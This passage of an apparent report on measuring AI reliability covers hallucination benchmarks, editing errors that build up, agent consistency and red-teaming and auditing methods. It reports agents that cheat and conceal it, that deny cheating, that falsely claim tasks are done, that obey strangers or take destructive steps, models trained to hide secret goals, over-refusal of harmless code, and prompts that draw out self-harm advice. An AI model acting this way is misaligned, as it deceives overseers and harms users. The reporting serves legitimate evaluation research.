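A high guessing rate doesn't mean that most of a model's answers are wrong, because the formula leaves out everything the model got right. Take two invented models that each face 100 questions:

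| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Guessing rate | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 13% |
| Model B | 40 | 6 | 54 | 10% | 13% |

Users have the same reason to doubt an answer from either model, even though model A answers more questions correctly and model B more often declines to answer when it would be wrong.

Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the benchmark overall, resembles model A. At maximum effort it answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, which implies that it answered about 12% incorrectly. So it guessed on more than half of the questions it didn't get right. But a model doesn't need much knowledge to have a low guessing rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest, at 8%. This fits Kalai and colleagues' point that abstaining takes little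 ability.

Models' knowledge has improved quickly. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

Published hallucination rates are easy to misread because each test defines the rate in its own way. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later the same day gave 2%. OpenAI said its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of the available model's performance. Neither number is comparable to the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which comes from a different test and is calculated only over questions the model failed to answer correctly.

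### How a low average error can coexist with large failures

These tests find weaknesses but don't show how they arise. Researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires of a large language model, so they can't easily tell which step went wrong. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, avoided this problem by training networks of about 40,000 parameters on an invented game in which every step is known.

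In each round, the network receives a board with four weights spread over five slots. The total weight in slot 1 determines whether the board is low, neutral or high. A high board switches a hidden mode on, a low board switches it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. When the mode is off, the next board has a 50% chance of being low, 25% of being neutral and 25% of being high. When the mode is on, the chances of low and high swap. The network must output these chances, so it has to use both the current board and earlier ones.

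The trained networks were almost perfect on average. But Tsiokos also built test sequences, such as a high board followed by up to eight neutral ones, and on the worst of these the predicted probabilities were off by about 25 percentage points in total. Predictions based on the opposite mode would be off by the same amount. In ordinary play, eight neutral boards in a row have a probability of (1/4)⁸, or about one in 65,000, so failures on them barely affect the average.

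The networks also misread 473 boards across three further training runs, counting each run separately. Of these, 433 had a slot-1 total at or next to one of the two cutoffs between categories, although such boards make up only about 4% of all possible boards.

Tsiokos then tested what the networks had learned, using a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal state. The networks had learned the arithmetic unevenly, depending on what the task rewarded. The probe could recover the slot-1 total for 97% to 98% of boards. For the other four slots, which the task never uses, the rate was only 5% to 10%, lower than before training.

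Tsiokos also trained some networks to output all five totals as well as the prediction. Although these networks got most of the totals right, they still misread 331, 725 and 637 boards in three runs. When he fed the totals into the prediction, the misreads fell to 117, 43 and 39. The training data were the same in both cases, so gaps in the data, which cause the errors in Gans's model, can't account for the difference.

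In another experiment, he started with three networks that computed the totals correctly on all 1,555 test sequences and trained them further on the prediction alone. After one update, they got 393, 5 and 518 sequences right. With a learning rate ten times lower, they kept nearly all of the skill after the first update. Further training can therefore damage a perfect skill, a possibility that Gans's model leaves out.

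The experiment used tiny networks playing one artificial game, with three runs per condition, and Tsiokos leaves open whether large models behave the same way. But it shows that a network can have a very low average error and still fail in large, specific ways, even when the rule is simple and training data is plentiful.

### Long jobs and errors that accumulate

People increasingly give language models whole documents to edit, and may not check every change. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) simulated this work with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark published in April 2026. It uses real documents from 52 professional domains, including accounts, recipes, subtitles, sheet music and code.

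The researchers use reversible tasks so that they can score edits without hiring an expert in each field. For example, they ask the model to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then ask it in a fresh session to merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference is damage. The main experiment chains ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, with each edit starting from the previous one's output.

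Software for each domain then compares the final document with the original by meaning rather than wording. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot.

All 19 models damaged the documents. The three best lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average for all 19 was 50%. The last column below gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

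| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large loss by edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

Although average scores decline smoothly, Laban and colleagues found that a model typically returns a document almost intact for several rounds and then loses 10 to 30 points or more in a single round. These rare large losses account for about 80% of all the damage. The better models had these losses later and less often, but were no better at avoiding small errors.

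Rare losses add up because nothing repairs them. If one edit drops 15 rows from a ledger, the next session starts from the shortened ledger, and nothing in it shows that the rows existed. Each new edit also risks another large loss. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of runs had a large loss in the first round trip. If the risk stayed at 6.5% and each round were independent, 1 − 0.935¹⁰ ≈ 49% of runs would have at least one after ten rounds. The actual figure was 38%, so the risk was not uniform, but 38% is still nearly six times the first-round figure.

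A quick check at the start is therefore misleading. A user who inspected Gemini's work after one round trip would find no large loss in 93.5% of cases and might reasonably stop looking. Early scores also poorly predicted which model would do better by the end. GPT-5 fell from 91.5 after two edits to 48.3 at the end, while Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, fell from 91.1 to 64.1.

Weaker models did damage mostly by deleting content, while the best models did so mostly by altering it. A missing page is easier to spot than a wrong figure in a complete-looking table, so a better model's remaining errors may be harder to notice.

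Performance varied greatly by domain. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro met the researchers' standard for readiness, a score of at least 98 after 20 edits, in only 11 of the 52 domains. Scores were lower on longer documents. GPT-5.4 finished at 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Giving GPT-5.4 tools to edit files and run code lowered its final score from 71.5 to 68.3, though the researchers used only a basic set-up and a better one might help.

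Users rarely ask a model to undo every other edit, so the 25% figure is not an estimate of the damage to expect in ordinary use. It also describes models from the spring of 2026. OpenAI's scores had risen from 14.7 to 71.5 between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, released 16 months apart, and its models have improved further since. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's test of finding eight items in texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. Finding items in a long text is different from editing one without damage, but the result suggests that models now have less difficulty with at least part of the work on long documents.

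### Agents that vary from run to run, or cheat

An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. People who rely on an agent need to know whether it will succeed again at a task it has already completed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the consistency of agents' results by running each task five times. It scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and averages the scores over tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

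Suppose one agent always completes the same 80% of tasks, and another completes each task in four out of five runs. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.36. A user can learn which tasks the first agent can do, but the second agent's past successes don't help the user predict when it will fail.

Consistency is one of twelve measures in the study. Others cover how well an agent handles reworded instructions and faulty tools, how well its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm it does when it breaks a rule. The first version appeared in February 2026, and a later revision covers 15 models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers used 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

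Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Agents often solved a task on some attempts and failed it on others. They handled tool failures well, but many were still sensitive to rephrased instructions. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate. On GAIA, however, their confidence was no better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest models it was worse.

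The overall score depends on some debatable choices, such as rewarding an agent for taking the same steps in the same order and for using similar amounts of computing. Many users wouldn't care about those, but they would care about consistency of results, which was also low across the models. The newest models did break rules less often, and most violations were not severe.

An agent can also appear to succeed by cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. It averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report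 this, so the person who set the task would see only that there was more space.

Of the 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The best current models therefore rarely cheat in these scenarios, but choosing a well-known developer doesn't guarantee a low rate, since Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon.

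A good result on one kind of failure also doesn't carry over to another. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, yet it guessed on 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly. Asking an agent whether it cheated may not reveal the cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

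## Red-teaming: searching for failures on purpose

The tests in the previous section start from tasks chosen in advance, so they mostly find failures on or close to those tasks. Red-teaming can search more widely because a person or a program uses each output to choose the next input. Much red-teaming imitates people who want to get past a model's safeguards, but the same methods also find failures that a user could run into by accident.

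Researchers paid people to look for such failures before chatbots were common. In the "Beat the Machine" contests of the early 2010s, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost asked online workers to find web pages that an automatic classifier would mislabel, such as hate speech that it rated as harmless. Workers earned more when the classifier was confident in its mistake, because an organisation that rechecks only the doubtful cases misses the confident errors. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published nearly 39,000 attempts by paid workers to draw harmful replies from language models. The same year, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind automated the work by having one language model write test questions for another, and found tens of thousands of offensive replies.

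### Working backwards from a failure

An investigator agent can start from an unwanted output and search for a prompt that produces it. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step method for training such agents. The model under investigation, or *target*, was usually Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

Finding a prompt that produces a given output is hard because the number of possible prompts is practically endless. Running a prompt through the target model and recording its response is easy, so Li and colleagues collected training data this way. They then fine-tuned a second model, the investigator, to predict the prompt from the response. In one experiment they used a million prompt-response pairs. The investigator wrote prompts on the right topic, but these often failed to produce the exact output.

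The researchers next used reinforcement learning. For each desired output, the investigator wrote several prompts, and the researchers calculated how probable each prompt made that output. They then compared the prompts in pairs and trained the investigator to favor the one that made the output more probable. This raised the success rate, but the investigator tended to rely on a single strategy, such as asking the target to repeat the output word for word, and getting a model to repeat a falsehood on request reveals little about the model.

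The last step pushes the investigator towards prompts it has not tried before. Li and colleagues ran several rounds of training and changed the reward to:

reward = log P(output | prompt) − λ × log P(prompt | earlier investigators)

The second term lowers the reward for prompts that earlier investigators would probably have written, and the constant λ sets the size of this penalty. Once "repeat after me" was penalized, later rounds found other approaches, such as a text that leads naturally into the desired output. Entropy, a measure of how varied the prompts are, fell from 0.90 to 0.40 with ordinary reinforcement learning. It rose to 1.43 when the researchers pooled the investigators from all four rounds.

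To look for factual errors, the researchers took 3,600 descriptions of common misconceptions, such as the belief that matadors wave red capes because the colour angers bulls. The investigator had to write a prompt that led the target to support the misconception. In the matador case, it generated a question about which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull. The target responded that the cape's movement and colour stimulate the bull's instinct to charge. An ordinary person could easily ask that question and would see nothing odd in the reply.

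The full method succeeded for 85% of the misconceptions, but the investigator had 25 tries at each. If each try had a 7% chance of working, independently of the others, at least one would succeed about 84% of the time (1 − 0.93²⁵). The reverse model from the first step reached 82%, so reinforcement learning and the push for variety added little on this task. Pooling 75 tries from three rounds raised the success rate to 93%.

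A single small model also served as both target and judge, and it seems to have counted some replies as failures too readily. One reply it labeled a hallucination was to a melodramatic first-person account of turning into a vampire, and the target may have been continuing the story.

### Behaviours too rare to learn from

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. Suppose one prompt draws a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries and a better prompt does so once in 1,000. If researchers sample 100 answers to each, they will see no dangerous answers from the first prompt 99% of the time and none from the second 90% of the time. Both prompts then usually get a reward of zero, so the investigator can't learn which is better.

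Transluce, a non-profit research lab, developed the *propensity bound* to deal with this. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the lab's work, Schwettmann (2025) explains that the method gives the investigator a smoother reward by sampling replies from a separate *proposal model*. This model should produce the rare kind of reply often. Researchers can then calculate how likely the target was to write each of those replies, even if it never wrote one during the test.

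An invented example shows the standard mathematics behind such a bound. Suppose only two possible replies to a prompt are dangerous, and the proposal model generates only those two.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the target writes it | 0.00008 | 0.00002 |
| Probability that the proposal model writes it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Target's probability ÷ proposal's probability | 0.00016 | 0.00004 |

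The target gives a dangerous reply with a total probability of 0.0001. The average of the two ratios, weighted by how often the proposal model writes each reply, is also 0.0001. This reweighting is *importance sampling*, the method that *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies to rare harmful outputs. With many possible replies and few samples, however, a handful of very large ratios can dominate the average and make it unstable. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios is steadier, and the result can never exceed the logarithm of the true probability:

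log P(dangerous reply) ≥ average of log(target's probability ÷ proposal's probability)

In the example, the right-hand side corresponds to a probability of √(0.00016 × 0.00004) = 0.00008, a little below the true value of 0.0001. If a better prompt makes both replies ten times as likely, the bound rises to 0.0008. The investigator gets credit for the improvement, although a direct test would probably have shown no dangerous reply with either prompt.

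A low bound doesn't show that a behaviour is rare. If the proposal model wrote only reply B, the bound would be 0.00002, a fifth of the true figure, because the bound would leave out the reply the target is more likely to give. The bound also describes how the target responds to a given prompt, and Schwettmann acknowledges that the techniques don't show how likely such situations are in real use.

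Transluce used the bound to train investigators against open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. According to a profile of the lab in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, ordinary-seeming prompts led some models to encourage self-harm. In Schwettmann's example, the investigator wrote as an anxious and depressed user asking for help, and a Qwen model advised the user to injure themselves.

### Strange replies to ordinary prompts

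*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SURF, a tool that searches for failures without training an investigator. It only needs to send prompts to a model and read the replies. SURF starts with a list of prompt features, such as "the query is in Russian" or "the query restricts the format of the answer". In each round, a language model typically writes 360 prompts, each combining up to five features. A judge model scores the replies from 0 to 100 for a chosen failure, such as wrongly contradicting the user. Features from prompts whose replies score high are more likely to be used in the next round.

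The tool found failures in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with routine code for purchasing vouchers, calling the request dangerous and likely illegal. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message about a child locked in a room as a riddle.

Murray and colleagues argue that such failures come from the way developers assemble training data. Each dataset teaches one behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or correcting false claims, but its examples also share accidental features of wording and format, and a model may learn to respond to those. If most short questions of the form "Is X true?" in the data contain a false claim, the model may learn to answer "no" to any such question.

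All 75 prompts that SURF finally selected for GPT-5.1 made it refuse a harmless request. All the prompts selected for Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the same, but only 1% of those selected for Claude Opus 4.5 did. These percentages measure how well the search worked, and we can infer almost nothing from them about how often the models refuse harmless requests in ordinary use. All three models also have newer versions.

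*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a much larger collection covering newer models, catalogues over 1,300 patterns of odd behaviour in six open models, each in response to a single user message. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. A model called Inkling gave sound advice about cleaning grout and then made a sexual advance. A Qwen model encouraged a seriously ill user to end his life to save his family money. Anyone would notice a reply in the wrong language, but a person in distress may not recognise encouragement to end their life as a malfunction.

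The researchers asked each model the same questions many times to see how often each behaviour recurred. Some appeared in 1% of replies and others in almost all. A user who gets a normal answer to one of these questions may therefore get a very different one on a second try.

Automated searches also exploit the judge's mistakes. An early version of the self-harm judge in this project counted "applying ice to skin" as a harmful recommendation. People reviewed the transcripts and revised the judging instructions until the judge's labels consistently matched their own. Without that step, a search can produce many false alarms, because prompts whose responses are wrongly labeled harmful score as well as prompts that reveal a real failure.

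### Auditing for a behaviour nobody has described

SURF and Li's investigators need a description of the failure to look for. Auditing agents have a harder task because they must find out what is wrong with a model without this description. Researchers test auditing agents by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether the agents identify it.

Anthropic described three agents of this kind in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). One investigated a model deliberately trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. Working alone, the agent found the goal in 13% of runs, and it often fixated on an early guess. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent runs would include at least one success about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so with many runs the remaining difficulty is probably recognising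 which finding is right.

Another agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to identify them. Anthropic also used its agents on real models before release. But the researchers developed the hidden-goal agent on the same game they used to test it, so the 42% may be too high for other models.

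In a broader test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They used four combinations of training methods for each behaviour, which produced 56 models. Some of the behaviours would matter to ordinary users, such as flattering them, inventing citations, or agreeing with them when they are wrong. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

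The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best added tool, which used another model to generate varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

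Extra information sometimes made the agent perform worse. When it received transcripts from an existing auditing program, its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. It noticed that a model deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but spotted a model withholding information out of concern for animals in 37, down from 60. The agent spent its time on leads from the transcripts and asked the target model fewer questions of its own. In other cases, it saw the evidence but misread it, such as when it interpreted a model's steadily rising enthusiasm as flattery.

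The researchers had planted these behaviours, so they knew the right answers when they marked the guesses. In a real audit, nobody can say which of ten guesses is right, and a behaviour that arises by accident may be harder or easier to find.

### People probing live agents

Failures can also come from how a model connects to other systems. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with their own email accounts, files, chat access and the ability to run commands. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers used the agents normally and also tried to break them. The paper describes eleven cases, including some in which agents obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information or used up computing resources in endless loops.

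In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner shared a secret with it and later pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its email set-up and did so after the researcher approved twice. The agent lost access to its mail, and nobody had reliably confirmed that the secret was gone. In several other cases, agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. A user who relied on such a report would have had no sign of the failure.

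Some failures happened without an attacker. One owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. The agent answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop, which a human assistant would have known anyway. The owner had to revise the instructions over several days to fix this.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, in a riskier set-up than its makers recommend. OpenClaw's guidelines advise against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent, and some of the agents had full administrative control of their machines. Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that such failures occur, which requires only one example of each. They did not try to estimate failure rates.

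### What a find shows

Finding a failure through red-teaming proves that it exists but not how often it occurs, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out. Its frequency in real use depends on how often the prompt triggers it and how often people write similar prompts. Suppose a prompt triggers a failure in 40% of replies, but only one conversation in a million contains anything similar. The failure then affects 0.4 conversations per million, which is still 40 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations.

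Red-teamers often report an *attack success rate*, the share of their goals that they achieved. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing these rates between models or methods is often invalid. In one earlier study, a new method for getting past safeguards had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. The new method counted as successful if the best of 392 replies was harmful, while the older method was judged on a single reply. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success per try, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98% of the time. The gap between the two rates could therefore reflect the number of tries as much as the quality of the method.

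Chouldechova and colleagues also examined what counted as a success, and found that another study's "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of ten prompts meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly did so.

An automated judge can also distort a comparison between systems. In one worked example, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%.

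### What an empty search shows

Suppose a search finds nothing. How reassuring this is depends on how common the failure would be and how the searcher chose the inputs. The easiest case is a fixed set of independent test prompts. If a failure occurs with probability p on each, the chance of seeing none in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated it for several sizes of test:

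| True failure rate | No failures in 520 prompts | In 2,100 prompts | In 10,000 prompts | In 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A widely used set of harmful requests has 520 prompts. If a model fails on none of them, that is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but a model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would probably get the same clean result. At 95% confidence, the result shows only that the failure rate is below about one in 174. Kaur therefore rejects the view that clean results are worthless. For common failures, they can even be stronger evidence than finding a failure.

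Suppose a model fails either 1% or 0.5% of the time. On average, 520 prompts should produce about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. Finding no failures favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. Finding one failure also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because both rates predict more than one. If the possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, finding no failures favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, while finding one favours the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1.

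These calculations assume that the test prompts resemble what users write. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Without reason to think that test prompts and real queries produce similar failures, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use.

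An adaptive search is even less like random sampling. If an expert tries 100 prompts and bases each on the reply to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Its value depends on how often the same campaign would succeed against a model that has the problem and against one that doesn't. If those chances are 90% and 10%, a campaign that finds nothing cuts the odds of the problem to a ninth of what they were (0.1 ÷ 0.9). If they are 90% and 85%, it cuts the odds by only a third (0.1 ÷ 0.15). A method that "succeeds" against almost any model can't distinguish good models from bad ones, so a high success rate doesn't guarantee a useful test.

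To measure how often an auditor finds a problem that exists, researchers need models known to have the problem, which AuditBench provides. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a particular hidden behaviour. They run an auditor that would find the behaviour 35.5% of the time if it were present and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.645 ÷ 1.645 ≈ 39%. With the best AuditBench tool, which would find the behaviour 58% of the time, it falls to about 30%.

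A better search method can also change which model looks safest. *BLOOM-WILT* describes an auditing method that learns from earlier conversations and samples the target model's rare replies more efficiently. The method beat a standard auditor in 30 of 32 combinations of four models and eight behaviours, and it overturned the standard auditor's safety rankings. The models that ranked as safer had looked that way partly because the standard auditor's search was weak.

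### From a find to a hypothesis

These limits apply to conclusions about how often failures occur and how safe a model is. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that aims only to prove that a failure exists or to find unforeseen problems. A biased search helps here because it focuses on cases where failures seem likely. Random sampling would be a slow way to discover, for example, that a model may mistake a request about vouchers for fraud.

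A single odd reply might still be a fluke, so it is best to test whether the failure recurs. Murray and colleagues tested the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches by rewording each prompt 20 times without changing its substance and sampling 100 replies to each version. The failure rates were generally in the tens of percent and fell only slightly with rewording, so most of these prompts had revealed a lasting weakness rather than a lucky combination of words.

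They then looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers have released all its training data. A second tool matched the failures to patterns in the data, and the researchers changed the data to test whether those patterns were responsible. For most commercial models, only the developers can do this. Knowing a cause also lets developers look for related failures that the original search missed.

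Red-teaming is the best source of such hypotheses, because a fixed benchmark covers only what its makers thought to include. But a search still depends on its starting points. SURF can't look for a kind of failure that nobody has described to it, and auditing agents miss many behaviours even when researchers have planted them. Once a search finds a new failure, developers can estimate its frequency from a random sample of conversations or a deployment simulation, as the section on forecasting explains.

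## Predicting which questions a model will get wrong

Red-teaming shows that a model can fail, but users need to know whether it will answer their particular question correctly. Gans's theory of jaggedness assumes that users can't tell. Researchers have tested how well people can predict this, and whether trained predictors or signals inside the model do better. The task is always to look at a question and estimate the chance that the model will answer it correctly, without seeing the model's answer.

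### How people generalise from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people use the answers they have seen from a model to predict how it will do on other questions. Each participant in an online survey estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. They call the rule behind these judgements the *human generalization function*. It gives a person's belief that a model will answer question x correctly, once the person has seen its answer to question x′.

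For most random pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's beliefs about the other, so the researchers searched for pairs where it did. BERT, a small language model, learned to predict these changes with an AUROC of 0.81, which suggests that people generalise in fairly regular ways. Their generalisations can still be wrong. For example, after seeing a model work out which position Claire was playing after several swaps in a football match, some participants became more confident that it could do the same for Alice. Llama-2 70B got Claire's position right but Alice's wrong.

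Vafa and colleagues use a mathematical example to explain how a stronger model can do worse in practice. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user tries both, decides correctly that A is good only for arithmetic, and decides wrongly that B can do all mathematics. With ten questions of each kind, the results might be:

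| | Questions the user asks | Right | Wrong | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if each error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Model B | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

Model B can answer everything that A can, but it is the worse choice for this user when errors are costly.

The researchers looked for this effect in eight models by scoring how well people's beliefs would match each model's results. GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) for a user who relies on a model whenever they are more than 50% confident in it, but the worst for a user who needs 99% confidence (0.379, against 0.392 for Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model). This reversal is small, because the score at the 99% threshold is roughly the average doubt people would have about questions the model gets wrong, so they would doubt GPT-4 only one or two percentage points less than Alpaca. The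 test also relied on beliefs simulated by BERT, and nobody actually chose questions for the models. All eight models are long out of date, and Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that people's expectations may change as they learn more about language models.

People tend to expect an AI to struggle with the same problems that people do. *Human Learning about AI* tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of them right, and its success was unrelated to how many people failed each problem. Participants expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard, although the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's results.

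Experience only partly corrected such expectations. In another experiment, the AI was worse than people at easy problems (66% right against 78%) and better at hard ones (66% against 23%). Participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI, and saw the result each time. Afterwards, 34% of those whose AI had a name and a human-like manner still gave it both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those whose AI was presented as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so these percentages are rough. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

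### Human difficulty as a guide

People are sometimes right to expect a model to fail on hard questions. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and text-editing tasks. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on the estimated percentage of people who would fail it. For almost every model and task, accuracy fell as difficulty rose. This differs from the ChatGPT result above, probably in part because the questions covered a much wider range of difficulty. The additions, for example, used numbers with between one and 100 digits.

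However, models still got easy questions wrong. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level of any task, after allowing for lucky guesses. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, and the only easy questions it answered almost perfectly were in science. When they failed, early models often produced something that wasn't an answer at all, which a user would notice, while later ones usually gave a plausible wrong answer. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question, and models seldom avoided hard questions much more often than easy ones.

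The study left out models that reason at length or use tools, and its claim that there is no safe region no longer holds in general. OpenAI's o1, for example, made no errors on most of the cleaned benchmarks described earlier. The finding that a question's difficulty for humans is a useful but imperfect guide to model errors has held up better.

Several later studies compared newer models with people question by question. They report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the questions have the same order of difficulty for both and 0 if the orders are unrelated. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used word puzzles from the *New York Times*, with data from 10,000 solvers per puzzle. The correlation was 0.41 for GPT-5-mini, 0.42 for a Claude Haiku model and about 0.3 for most of the open models. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans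 Do?* (2026) used code deliberately made hard to read, and found average correlations of 0.24 to 0.30 for reasoning models and no relation for other models. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared children with models that process images, and found mostly small positive correlations within each task. Mentally rotating flat shapes was easier for people than rotating solid ones, but the reverse was true for the models.

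A correlation of 0.3 is not much help to a user. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve and two questions are picked at random, the one that people find harder is also harder for the model about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

How well human difficulty predicts a model's errors also depends on the model and its settings. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared models' results with students' error rates on South Korea's national university entrance exam. Extra reasoning time changed which questions the models solved as well as how many, and the match with human difficulty varied between model families. The researchers had converted the questions to a short-answer format, so the students' error rates measure difficulty only approximately.

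Human judgement did better in *SciPredict* (2026), which tested whether models could predict the outcomes of scientific experiments. Models were more accurate on predictions that human experts had rated as easier or more feasible to make, but their accuracy didn't follow the models' own ratings. Experts may therefore be able to tell which questions in their field not to give a model, even though ordinary users generally can't.

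### Asking the model, and reading its activations

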